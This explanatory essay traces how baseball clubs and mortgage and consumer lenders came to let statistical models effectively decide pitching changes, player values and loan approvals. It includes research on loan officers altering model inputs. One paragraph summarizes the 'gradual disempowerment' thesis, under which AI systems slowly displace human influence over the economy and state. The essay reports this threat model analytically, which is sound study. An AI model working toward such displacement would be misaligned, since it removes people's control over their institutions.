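# How Organizations Cede Decision Authority to Quantitative Models

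## What it means for a model to hold authority

A quantitative model is a procedure that turns recorded data into a prediction, a score or an instruction. Over about thirty years, American baseball clubs and financial firms came to rely on these models for many decisions that experienced people used to make on their own judgement, such as which players to sign, when to change pitchers, whom to lend to and how much risk a trading desk may carry. In most cases, nobody formally transferred the decision to the model. The manager still picks the pitcher and the bank still approves the loan, but both now go against the model less often and can face more serious consequences when they do.

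In baseball, the decision to replace a tiring pitcher belongs to the manager, who runs the team during games. In October 2003, the Boston Red Sox led the New York Yankees by three runs in the eighth inning of a game whose winner would go to the World Series. Boston's star, Pedro Martínez, had thrown 100 pitches by the end of the seventh. As The Ringer's *Revisiting the Grady Little Game, 15 Years Later* (2018) recounts, opponents had batted .370 that season, a very high average, between the 106th and 120th pitches of his starts. The manager, Grady Little, knew the figure, as did the executives and analysts in the club's front office. Little walked to the mound, asked Martínez whether he had enough left, and kept him in. The Yankees tied the game that inning and won it in the eleventh.

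Seventeen years later, in Game 6 of the 2020 World Series, Tampa Bay Rays manager Kevin Cash took out his starting pitcher, Blake Snell, after 73 pitches. Snell had struck out nine Los Angeles Dodgers and allowed only two hits, but Mookie Betts was about to bat against him for the third time. The Rays tried not to let starting pitchers face the same hitter a third time in a game, according to the Associated Press's *Rays manager roasted for pulling ace Blake Snell early* (2020). The Dodgers scored twice that inning and won the championship.

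Both managers had the same right to choose, and both choices turned out badly. Little had gone against his club's numbers, and eleven days later the Red Sox declined to keep him. The general manager, Theo Epstein, said no single decision had settled the matter. But the club's president, Larry Lucchino, said the owners wanted a manager whose decisions were "more synchronous with our player-acquisition and development decisions." Cash had followed his club's approach, as he often did in the fifth or sixth inning, though he denied there had been a set plan.

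The statistical case for removing Martínez in 2003 was not very strong. The .370 average was based on just 106 pitches. A later simulation by Tom Tippett, a longtime Red Sox analyst, put Boston's chance of winning at 79 percent if Martínez stayed in to face one key hitter and 82 percent if a reliever faced him instead. Still, Little's way of managing nearly disappeared. The Ringer counted 231 outings of at least 120 pitches in 2003 and 12 in 2018.

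### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In this account, whether the two separate depends on who knows more. A superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal. But if he has studied the options and she has not, she would be choosing without knowing the alternatives and may well pick something worse. So long as the two want roughly similar things, her best course is to approve his proposal, which leaves her with formal authority and him with real authority.

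This is more likely when a superior has too many matters to study each one, or when an urgent decision leaves her little time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved, by which time they usually have little choice but to approve it.

Hard information is information that other people can check, such as a batting average. Soft information depends on the person who gathered it, such as Little's sense that Martínez had plenty left. When the two conflict, the person with the soft information has a harder time defending a decision afterwards.

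The theory needs one adjustment to apply to models. The subordinate in the theory is a person, who may favour a project because it helps his career or saves him effort. A model has no such interests, but somebody chose what it predicts, which data it uses and where the cut-off falls, and those choices may not match what the person using it wants. A model holds real authority over a decision when its output effectively determines what happens, regardless of who has the right to decide.

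A model's authority is hard to observe directly. The most visible evidence is the override, a human decision that differs from the model's recommendation. Few overrides may mean that people have stopped resisting the model or that they agree with it. Cash's decision in 2020 could be read either way.

### The people involved

A baseball club's owner hires a general manager, who signs and trades players and usually chooses the field manager. Many clubs now also have a president of baseball operations above the general manager. Scouts watch players in person to judge their promise, and analysts build models from data. The field manager writes the lineup and makes the tactical decisions during games, with input from scouts and analysts, according to Major League Baseball's entry *Manager*.

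Baseball front offices have grown a great deal. Terry Francona, who now manages the Cincinnati Reds, recalls in Sports Illustrated's *What's the Boss?* that when he started with the Philadelphia Phillies before the 1997 season, the front office was a general manager, an assistant "and that was about it." Clubs today often employ 50 analysts. The article lists a modern manager's duties, which include taking public responsibility for decisions he did not make.

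A loan officer takes an application and judges whether the borrower will repay, though in mortgage lending an underwriter often does the closer review. A trader buys and sells securities with the bank's money, while a risk manager estimates how much the bank could lose and holds traders to limits. Regulators are public agencies that examine banks and issue rules or guidance on how they operate, including how they use models.

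### Five stages

Between a manager who ignores statistics and a machine that makes the call alone, there are several intermediate arrangements. It helps to separate five.

1. The model informs. Ben Lindbergh, a former front-office intern, remembers in The Ringer's *Keep MLB Front Offices Away From the Field* (2026) that he helped assemble binders of statistics which sometimes sat unseen in the dugout. In lending, a loan officer may weigh a credit score, a number that ranks borrowers by their estimated risk of failing to repay, as one factor among several, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007).

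2. The model recommends. Phillies players began carrying cards in 2018 with advice on opposing hitters, which they could follow or not. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, produced a one-page worksheet in the 1990s that added up risk points and suggested accepting loans with 15 or fewer, as Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, describe.

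3. The model's output is the default, meaning that it takes effect unless someone intervenes. The Miami Marlins planned for 2026 to have the dugout signal a first option for every pitch, according to Bandwagon's *The call is coming from inside the dugout*, drawing on analysis from before the game. Some mortgage lenders in the late 1990s ran every application through an automated system and had people underwrite only those it did not accept, as Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, report.

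4. Departures need permission or justification. A mild version is Francona's feeling that he owes his club a reason for each decision and should not guess. A firmer one is a letter that Freddie Mac sent to lenders in July 1995, which told them to treat a credit score below 620 as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay "unless there are extenuating circumstances."

5. The model acts without a person. In 2023 a fully automated system called balls and strikes in the first three games of each series in Triple-A, the highest minor league, according to INFORMS (2025). In consumer lending, a credit-scoring system in the Federal Reserve's sense approves or rejects an application mechanically, and running it on a few million cases costs little more than running it on a few hundred.

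The same software can operate at more than one stage. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, released in 1995, rated most applications either "accept" or "caution." Freddie Mac would buy a loan rated "accept" with no further analysis, while a file rated "caution" went back to a human underwriter.

Before 1990, loan officers applied cut-offs themselves, such as a maximum share of income that could go to mortgage payments, and used their own judgement on marginal files. Louise Beyler of Georgia, who was self-employed and earned $19,000 a year, wanted to buy a $105,500 home. Payments would take nearly 45 percent of her income, and many lenders would have turned her down. With automated underwriting, she was approved in three days. Her case is a flattering example, taken from a 1996 article on the technology's promise. The lender kept the right to refuse her. But American Banker's *Underwriting Software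 Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* reported that Freddie Mac was telling the industry its software judged borrowers with "consistency and accuracy no human underwriter can match." A loan officer who believes that is much like the poorly informed superior in Aghion and Tirole's theory.

Decisions do not always move steadily from a model informing people to a model acting alone. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Major League Baseball, after testing full automation in the minor leagues, settled on a challenge system for 2026. The umpire's call stands unless the batter, pitcher or catcher appeals to the automated strike zone, whose ruling is final.

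### Two short timelines

Baseball players were losing control over tactics long before computers. The early dates below come from historians Lindbergh cites.

- 1878: The National League bars managers from the bench, partly because owners think tactics belong to the players. It drops the ban after a few years.
- Early 1900s: Managers commonly signal instructions from the bench.
- 2003: The Red Sox, with the statistical writer Bill James newly among their advisers, part with Little.
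- 2016: The league tells clubs not to mark fielders' positions on the grass with paint, chalk or golf tees.
- 2018: An umpire confiscates a Phillies pitcher's scouting card. The league rules the next day that players may carry them.
- September 2025: The Marlins call every pitch from the dugout over nine games.
- March 2026: The Milwaukee Brewers try dugout cards that tell players when to challenge an umpire's call. The league stops them after one spring game.

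Lending started earlier with statistics, and its regulators have been more involved.

- Late 1950s: Large retail stores and finance companies begin to use credit scoring.
- End of the 1970s: Most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers use it.
- 1989: The first modern version of the FICO score, a general-purpose credit score, appears.
- 1994–95: Freddie Mac pilots and then releases Loan Prospector. Its counterpart Fannie Mae releases Desktop Underwriter on a similar schedule.
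- 1997: The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, issues guidance for examining credit-scoring models.
- 2011: Regulators set out a broader framework for managing the risks of bank models.
- 2023: Lenders use Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system for about two-thirds of new American mortgages, by Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's figures.
- April 2026: The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replace the 2011 framework, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. They also withdraw the 1997 guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

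### Whose authority, and why these two cases

Saying that a model took over a decision can hide who gained from the change. When the Marlins call pitches from the dugout, catchers lose a choice to coaches and analysts. Peter Bendix, who runs the club's baseball operations, said in February 2026 that the policy was one "we're not going to compromise." Lindbergh points out that Miami's catchers were young and lacked the standing to protest. The San Francisco Giants' new manager, Tony Vitello, suggested the same policy and then backed away, partly because of resistance inside the organization. The Giants' head of baseball operations is Buster Posey, once one of the best defensive catchers in the game. The case for the policy was presumably much the same in both cities, but the people who stood to lose by it had more influence in San Francisco.

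Lending also changed in this way. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) describes how each bank chooses its scoring models and sets its cut-off scores to suit its appetite for risk. Loan officers therefore apply a cut-off that someone more senior has set. Mortgage lenders could use Loan Prospector's proprietary rules without seeing them, so part of the loan officer's judgement passed to statisticians at another company. Some control may also have passed to nobody in particular, since the people who set a cut-off seldom look at individual cases.

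Baseball and lending are good places to study model authority because both have long records and measurable results. Clubs know what followed each pitch, and lenders eventually learn who repaid. But results are easier to measure than to explain. The Marlins' pitchers rose from 25th in the league in earned run average, a measure of runs allowed, to ninth early in 2026, but Fox Sports (2026) cautioned that nobody could say how much of that was due to the new system. Models may also look better in these two fields than they would elsewhere, because winning a game and getting a loan repaid are unusually clear goals.

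Competition is also strong in both. Jason Varitek, a Red Sox coach and former catcher, said of pitch-calling from the dugout, "If it works, all 30 teams will be doing it." But competition does not always favour models. FanGraphs' *Scouting in the Age of Machines* (2026) argues that once every club has good data, good scouting can become an advantage.

The same competitive pressure is central to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, a much larger claim about AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the work and decisions those systems now depend on. Organizations that kept people in charge would lose ground to those that did not, and institutions that no longer needed people would have less reason to serve them.

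## How expert judgement was turned into numbers

A model can take over a decision only after people have turned both the information behind the decision and the result it should produce into numbers. Grady Little's sense that Pedro Martínez had plenty left never entered a database, so no calculation could weigh it against the .370 average. A goal such as "win the game" has to become a quantity such as runs, and "lend to reliable people" has to become one such as the share of borrowers who fall three months behind.

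Baseball was unusually well suited to quantification. Foster, O'Reilly and Naidu (2021), in *Playing-Side Analytics in Team Sports*, point out that a hitter faces the ball alone, whereas a soccer forward depends on his teammates' passes and runs. Play also stops after every pitch, so there is time to record what happened. And a club plays 162 games in a regular season, compared with 38 in soccer's English Premier League, so luck is more likely to even out.

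Earnshaw Cook published *Percentage Baseball* in 1964 and Bill James began his yearly *Baseball Abstracts* in 1977, but for many years this statistical work had little effect inside most baseball clubs.

### What a bunt costs

Run expectancy is the average number of runs a team scores from a given situation to the end of the inning. A situation is the combination of which bases are occupied and how many batters are out. Marchi's *Value of Plays Using Run Expectancy* sets out 24 situations, because there are eight possible arrangements of runners on the three bases, each with zero, one or two outs.

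Filling in the table takes a lot of data but no difficult mathematics. For FanGraphs' *The Run Expectancy Matrix, Reloaded for the 2020s* (2025), the analyst Ben Clemens took every play from the first eight innings of regular-season games since 2021, noted the situation and counted the runs that followed in that inning. He left out the ninth because the home team stops batting once it takes the lead, which would distort the averages. These are some of his figures for 2021 to 2024:

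| Runner on | No outs | One out | Two outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First base | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Second base | 1.14 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Third base | 1.37 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

In a sacrifice bunt, the batter taps the ball softly, accepting that he will be out so that a runner can advance. With a runner on first and no outs, a team can expect 0.90 runs. After a successful bunt, it has a runner on second and one out, and can expect 0.71. Advancing the runner adds 0.24 expected runs, but the out subtracts 0.43, so even a successful bunt lowers expected runs by 0.19. In the higher-scoring seasons from 2000 to 2004, the same bunt lowered them by 0.22.

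The same method can measure the value of other tactics. Using early 2025 figures, FanGraphs calculates that stealing third base with one out gains 0.19 runs, while getting caught loses 0.57. A runner must therefore succeed three times out of four to break even.

These figures are averages, so they leave out the particulars of the situation a manager faces. Major League Baseball's version of the table, in Baseball Savant's *Game Strategy Explorer*, does not account for which teams or players are involved. If the next batter is a very weak hitter, giving up his turn reduces expected runs by less than the table implies. In *Strategies using the ERM*, a set of class exercises, Baumer (2025) asks students to consider a tied ninth inning in which one run would win the game. The manager then needs the best chance of scoring at least once, and a bunt can sometimes improve that chance while lowering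 the average number of runs. A manager who bunts in the ninth may therefore be using a different measure from the one in the table.

### From plays to players

Run expectancy can also help value players, though this requires another choice. *Lecture 6*, an introduction to the subject, begins with two singles that Shohei Ohtani hit for the Dodgers on March 20, 2024. The first came with two outs and nobody on base. The second came with one out and runners on first and second, and it drove in a run. On the 2021–24 averages, the first was worth 0.13 runs. The second was worth a full run if the other runner stopped at second, because a run scored and there were still runners on first and second with one out.

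But Ohtani did not put those runners on base, so most ratings of hitters give every single the same credit, a little under half a run, which is roughly a single's average value across all situations. That is sensible for predicting how well he will hit next year, but less so for deciding which player did most to win last night's game.

Wins above replacement, or WAR, builds on this kind of accounting. It estimates how many more games a club wins with a particular player than it would with a replacement, meaning someone it could sign cheaply or call up from the minor leagues. The calculation starts with the runs a player adds through batting, baserunning and fielding, compared with an average player. It then adds credit for more demanding fielding positions, adds the gap between an average player and a replacement (about 20 runs over a full season), and converts the total to wins at about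 ten runs per win.

A hypothetical shortstop is 20 runs better than average as a hitter, 2 as a baserunner and 5 as a fielder. He gets another 7 runs for playing shortstop and 20 for the replacement gap. The total is 54 runs, or 5.4 wins.

Wins above replacement (WAR) lets a general manager compare a powerful first baseman with a shortstop who fields brilliantly and hits poorly, which is useful to someone with a fixed payroll. But it also has judgements built into it. One public version rates pitchers mainly on strikeouts, walks and home runs, on the theory that they have little control over what happens to other batted balls. Another starts from the runs they allowed. Their values for a pitcher's season can differ by more than a win. These choices affect pay as well as reputations, because since 2022 the league and the players' union have used a form of WAR to share out part of a $50 million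 annual bonus pool for younger players.

Until recently, most of the inputs were outcomes such as hits, outs and runs. In 2015 Major League Baseball introduced Statcast in all 30 ballparks. The system originally combined radar with cameras but has relied mainly on cameras since 2020. It records how fast and at what angle the ball leaves the bat, how a pitch spins and moves, and how far and how fast each fielder runs.

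Statcast made it possible to separate skill from luck more quickly. In the traditional record, a line drive hit straight at the shortstop counts as an out, the same as a weak ground ball. With Statcast, an analyst can look up what usually happens to balls hit at that speed and angle, and may find that most of them become hits. Teams also used the data for tactics. The Houston Astros, for example, positioned their fielders using Statcast maps of where batted balls landed, according to INFORMS.

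Statcast also measured skills that scouts used to judge, such as a player's arm strength or his first step towards a fly ball. Executives once had to decide how far to trust a scout's description of these skills. Now they can look up a figure and compare it with everyone else's in the league. Other parts of a scout's report, such as how a 19-year-old copes with failure, are still much harder to measure.

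### How a scorecard judges a borrower

Someone has to define failure even in lending, where the target seems easier because a borrower either repays or does not. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) counts a mortgage as a default if, in its first 24 months, the borrower falls at least 90 days behind, the loan becomes part of a bankruptcy, foreclosure begins or the lender writes the loan off. A borrower whose trouble begins in the third year is not counted as a default.

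Kiefer and Mayock call logistic regression the traditional workhorse of consumer credit modelling. A logistic model multiplies each recorded fact about an applicant by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between zero and one. If a higher score *s* means a safer borrower, the formula is:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^s)

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Statisticians find the weights by fitting the formula to past loans with known outcomes. The example below uses invented weights and applicants.

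| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Years in current job (+0.1 each) | 2 years: +0.2 | 8 years: +0.8 |
| Debt payments as a share of income (−0.04 per percentage point) | 10%: −0.4 | 30%: −1.2 |
| Missed payments in the past year (−0.5 each) | none: 0 | one: −0.5 |
| Score | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Probability of default | 5.7% | 10.9% |

Suppose the lender rejects anyone whose probability of default is above 10 percent. A gets the loan and B does not, despite B's much steadier job. If B's debt payments took 20 percent of his income instead of 30, his score would rise to 2.5, his probability of default would fall to 7.6 percent and he would pass. He would also pass, with no change in his circumstances, if the lender raised its limit to 12 percent.

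Lenders often convert the weights into whole-number points, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Either way, the form has no place to record why B missed his payment. A loan officer might know that he was in hospital that month and paid as soon as he got home, or that his employer is about to close.

### What a superior can use

*Information: Hard and Soft* (Liberti and Petersen, 2019) would call what the loan officer knows about B soft information and B's debt payments hard information. Two loan officers who interview B may form different impressions of him, but they should get the same total when they add up the debt payments on his bank statements.

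Whether a judgement can be proved to others matters more in a large organization than in a small one. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2000; final version 2002) starts from the puzzle that merged banks tended to cut their lending to small businesses sharply, even though the loans they gave up were, on average, profitable. Stein's explanation is that lending to small firms relies on soft information. A loan officer may come to believe that a company's president is honest, prudent and hardworking, but she cannot prove it in a report to her superiors.

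Stein imagines a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas. If he runs his own small bank, he can lend to the businesses he judges to be sound, so he has reason to get to know them. If he works for a large bank, someone at headquarters may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and cut his budget. He cannot convince headquarters otherwise, because he cannot pass on the kind of knowledge he has. His effort is then wasted, and if he expects this, he will put less effort into getting to know the businesses.

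Hard information reverses the incentive. A loan officer can pass tax returns and payment records up the hierarchy, and good ones may win more money for his branch, so he may do more research than he would on his own. Aghion and Tirole's theory implies that subordinates generally lose motivation when they lose authority, but in Stein's version this happens only when their information is soft.

This arrangement lets a large bank compare Little Rock with Tulsa and move money to where the better loans are, which two independent banks cannot do. But Stein also expects local managers to spend too much time writing reports and too little learning things that do not fit in them. The merger evidence is consistent with his theoretical model but does not prove that soft information was the cause. Still, the model explains how expert judgement can fade without anyone forbidding it, because people stop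 collecting information their superiors cannot use.

### When lenders stopped asking

American subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit, offer a very large test of this. Lenders can sell loans to investors, a process known as securitization. The share of new subprime loans they sold this way rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006.

An investor who buys thousands of loans can see each borrower's credit score, but not what a loan officer thought of the borrower. The price therefore depends only on hard information, such as the score, and a lender who spends money investigating applicants more closely can't sell the loans for more. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that lenders responded by ceasing to collect soft information, such as the loan officer's opinion, and that this undermined the models investors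 relied on.

Suppose two applicants have identical credit scores. After interviewing them, a careful loan officer lends to one and turns the other away. The data then include only the first, and a statistician concludes that people with this score usually repay. Later, the lender drops the interview and lends to both. Borrowers with this score are now a riskier group, but the model has no way to detect the difference.

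Rajan and colleagues studied securitized subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006. Two pieces of hard information, the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. Borrowers with the same score also got increasingly similar rates, and the change was greatest among those with low scores, for whom a closer look would have been most valuable.

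They then fitted a logistic model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans, but it predicted too few in every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted within two years, 7.8 percentage points more than the model had predicted. The errors were larger for loans made in 2005 and 2006. Falling house prices were an obvious possible cause, so the researchers tried two stricter versions. One refitted the model each year using all earlier loans. The other did the same but also included the actual change in house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known.

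| Average shortfall in predicted defaults (percentage points) | Loans from 2005 | Loans from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted each year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted model with later house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

House prices clearly explain much of the error, but even with perfect knowledge of them the model would have predicted too few defaults. The pattern of the errors also fits the theory. From 2003 onwards, they were larger for borrowers who had supplied little documentation of their income and assets. For low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization had grown so much, the same method predicted defaults with an average error close to zero.

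Soft information is by definition missing from the data, so the researchers had to infer that lenders had stopped collecting it. They considered other explanations, such as that cheaper funding might have led lenders to accept riskier people. Interest rates for borrowers with the same score converged, but they should have spread out if lenders had been accepting more risk.

Kiefer and Mayock pose a more serious challenge. They examined mortgages from across the market made between 2004 and 2016 and found that default models could also be very inaccurate after 2008, when the private securitization that Rajan and colleagues had studied had almost disappeared. More sophisticated machine-learning models had the same problem. Kiefer and Mayock attribute these errors to continual changes in the link between what lenders record at the start of a loan and the events that later cause default, such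 as a fall in house prices. Training on both good and bad economic times made the logistic model more stable but did little for the machine-learning method they tested.

The two accounts are compatible. Securitization is probably one of several reasons these models failed. The broader finding is, if anything, more worrying, because it means a model can stop working even if lenders don't change their behavior.

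### Changing the inputs

Another weakness of hard information is that someone has to enter it. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses records of 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A computer rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected applications that missed the cut-off. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the information they had entered and request a new rating.

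She also had a reason to, because loan officers could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary, based largely on how much they lent. Their pay did not depend on whether borrowers repaid. The bank later checked a random sample of files but did not verify each loan before granting it.

In one application from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The loan officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and existing debts of €23,000, which produced a rating of 12 and missed the cut-off of 11. She raised the income to €1,950, cut the debts to €10,000 and got an 11. Then she seems to have hesitated, because she rejected the loan by hand and corrected the debts to €19,000, which made the rating miss the cut-off again. She changed the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

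The official records kept only the last attempt, but a little-used risk-management system had stored every attempt, generally without the loan officers' knowledge. Berg and colleagues searched these attempts for a pattern. On January 1, 2009, the bank had tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11. Before the change, loan officers ran an average of 2.09 ratings for applicants who first scored 14 and 3.23 for those who first scored 15. Afterwards, the jump occurred at the new cut-off, where they ran an average of 1.93 ratings for applicants who first scored 11 and 2.76 for those who first scored 12.

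Some of these extra attempts must have been honest corrections, but loans with extra attempts defaulted more often, which correcting mistakes should not cause. Among loans that finished exactly on the new cut-off, 10.1 percent of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8 percent of the rest. Under the old cut-off, the figures were 12.2 and 7.1 percent. Default was also more common when the attempts came in quick succession and when the loan officer had lowered the customer's recorded debts or expenses, which are easier to leave out than income is to invent. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that the bank's incentives reduced its return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

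This does not mean the bank should have gone back to relying on its loan officers' judgement. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a corporate experiment that switched loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based on volume. The officers made 31 percent more loans, the loans were 15 percent larger, and default rates rose by 28 percent. The incentives also gave the officers more influence over approvals. Rewarding loan officers for volume seems to cause problems whether they argue for a loan or enter the numbers used to assess it.

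The European bank had taken away its loan officers' formal authority to approve a rejected applicant, but some kept a degree of real authority because they controlled the model's inputs. This was worse than the authority to override the model openly, because a file with an altered debt figure looks normal and gives others no visible decision to question.

### Who picks the numbers

The bank's managers had more influence than any of these loan officers. They moved the cut-off from 14 to 11 because they were worried about the European economy and wanted to keep the risk of their loans steady. This excluded a whole class of applicants at more than 1,000 branches. But the managers left the loan officers' sales targets unchanged, so staff had to sell as many loans as before to a smaller pool of eligible customers. Managers set both the cut-off and the targets, and much of the manipulation followed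 from the conflict between the two.

Whoever chooses the measure and the target decides much of the result before anyone looks at a particular case. If an analyst ranks baseball tactics by average runs, most bunts will look like mistakes. In lending, defaults in the third year don't affect a credit score if the statistician who built it counted only those in the first two.

As with Loan Prospector, these people often work outside the organization that uses the model. Many lenders use generic scores, which outside firms build from credit bureau records. Bhide (2017) describes this as effectively outsourcing the screening of borrowers, and notes that FDIC guidance makes it easier than developing a custom model. Under that guidance, an examiner does not need more information about the scoring system if the lender uses a generic score. Examiners have more questions about a custom model, because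 facts such as wealth and education may improve its predictions but also tend to correlate with race, sex or age. There are good reasons for that scrutiny, but it gives lenders an incentive to adopt someone else's measure. A loan officer who thinks that measure leaves out something important may then find that nobody at her own bank can change it.

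## Better predictions and the rivals who copied them

The simplest explanation for the shift is that the models made better decisions than the people they replaced. There is good evidence for this in psychology and baseball, and less in investing. But accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because baseball clubs kept hiring analysts long after analytics had stopped giving most of them an advantage.

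### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person from facts such as test results, life history and an interviewer's ratings. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts and makes a judgment. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a formula combines them in a fixed way. Meehl's 1954 book, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gathered between 16 and 20 studies that had tried both. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

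Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. If a formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should disregard the prediction. Grady Little believed he had similarly decisive information about Pedro Martínez in 2003, but a hunch can feel just as decisive as a fact like the broken leg.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average than those of experts. The mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in 6 to 16 percent. More experienced experts fared no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed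 the person. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies in mental health, also found statistical methods better, but only somewhat.

Ten percent is a modest gain, and in many of the studies neither the formula nor the human judge was clearly more accurate. But a formula can take over a decision without being more accurate. If it only matches human judgment, a lender has a good reason to use it because it costs so little to run.

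These studies mostly test how well people combine information, and they provide less evidence about how well people gather it. A formula that used the interviewer's ratings in Meehl's file still depended on the interviewer's judgment. The formula adds consistency. A scorecard takes off the same half point for a missed payment each time, while a loan officer may treat it as serious on Monday and trivial on Friday.

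### What Oakland noticed

In 2002, the Oakland Athletics won 103 games with a payroll of about $40 million. The Yankees also won 103 and spent roughly three times as much. Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball* (2003) credited Oakland's general manager, Billy Beane, with buying skills that other clubs undervalued, especially the ability to reach base.

On-base percentage is roughly the share of a hitter's turns at bat in which he reaches base, including by a walk, which he gets when the pitcher throws four pitches outside the strike zone. Slugging percentage, which excludes walks, is the average number of bases he gains per official at-bat, so a home run counts four times as much as a single.

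Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, tested Lewis's claim in two steps. They first estimated how much each skill contributed to winning, using 150 team seasons. Audette (2020), in *A Replication and Cross-Validation of Hakes and Sauer's "An Economic Evaluation*, an undergraduate thesis, reproduced the estimate almost exactly. In the original it was:

winning percentage = 0.500 + 2.032 × (on-base gap) + 0.900 × (slugging gap)

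A club whose on-base percentage is 0.010 higher than its opponents' on-base percentage against it can expect about 3.3 extra wins over 162 games. The same gap in slugging percentage adds about 1.5 wins.

This overstates the difference a little, because clubs vary more in slugging. From 1999 to 2019, the standard deviation across clubs was 0.015 for on-base percentage and 0.027 for slugging. A one-standard-deviation gap is therefore worth about 4.9 wins for on-base percentage and 3.9 for slugging.

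The second step was to see which skills clubs paid for. Before *Moneyball*, clubs underpaid for on-base percentage relative to slugging, so a club could win more games for the same money by signing hitters who reached base more often. Hakes and Sauer found that in 2004, the year after the book came out, clubs no longer underpaid for on-base percentage.

The evidence that clubs mispriced hitters before 2004 is stronger than the evidence that they then learned to price them properly. Hakes and Sauer themselves called the link between the spread of statistical knowledge and the change in pay suggestive. *A New Test of the Moneyball Hypothesis* questions their method partly because prices corrected so fast. Many players are on multi-year contracts, so new ideas about their value should take a while to show up in average pay. When Audette extended the data to 2019, on-base percentage still had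 almost twice the effect of slugging on winning, but the correct pricing of 2004 did not last.

### What the scouts wrote down

Oakland's success showed that other clubs had missed something, but it did not show how good the scouts were. *What we learned from our unprecedented access* (Lindbergh and Arthur, 2019) analysed the 73,000 reports from 1991 to 2003 in the Cincinnati Reds' scouting database, which a former member of the club's front office gave to The Ringer in 2019.

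Scouts grade players on a scale from 20 to 80, with 50 as the major-league average. The Reds' grades correlated moderately with how well players later performed and how long their careers lasted. But The Ringer (2019) reports that some scouts were habitually generous and others strict, and that most avoided extreme grades, which made it harder to tell players apart. In *Down on the Farm Podcast 11/10/26* (Lane, 2026), Arthur discusses why scouts' projections converge and how their incentives often reward caution.

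The club's database is also missing many of its scouts' negative opinions. According to a club source quoted in the online discussion *Everyday type player. Alot like Noochie Varner* (2019), senior scouts who disliked a player often did not bother to write a report. The surviving reports are therefore not a full measure of the scouts' accuracy.

The Toronto Blue Jays had a simpler version of the problem Meehl identified. Keith Law, who joined their front office in the early 2000s, found that the club averaged a player's grades for five skills to get his overall grade. Running speed therefore counted for a fifth of the overall grade, although the general manager had made clear he did not care whether players could run. Even if the scouts had graded every skill perfectly, the overall grade would have been wrong for the club's purposes. Law also pushed for a new grade for plate discipline, a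 hitter's judgement of which pitches to leave alone, because he thought scouts might not consider it unless the form included it.

Clubs have since learned to get more from the same reports. Sig Mejdal, an executive who worked for St. Louis, Houston and Baltimore, described adjusting grades for each scout's habits. A 55 from a scout who rarely goes above 50 is high praise, so the club's projection might treat it as a 59.7, while the report still shows 55. He said scouts added "tremendous predictive ability" even after a club had learned all it could from the statistics, but in his account the model determined how much each opinion counted.

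TrackMan, a radar system, brought measurements like Statcast's to minor-league and college ballparks. Michael Plassmeyer, a University of Missouri pitcher, threw an unimpressive fastball of about 90 miles per hour and had a poor record after two seasons, so a scout with a radar gun would have had little reason to notice him. Measurements showed that his fastball had a high spin rate and would work best high in the strike zone, but he had always thrown it low. He changed his approach and struck out 103 batters in his third season. The Seattle Mariners drafted him in the fourth round in 2018, and someone in their front office confirmed that the TrackMan data were part of his appeal.

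### People and machines in investing

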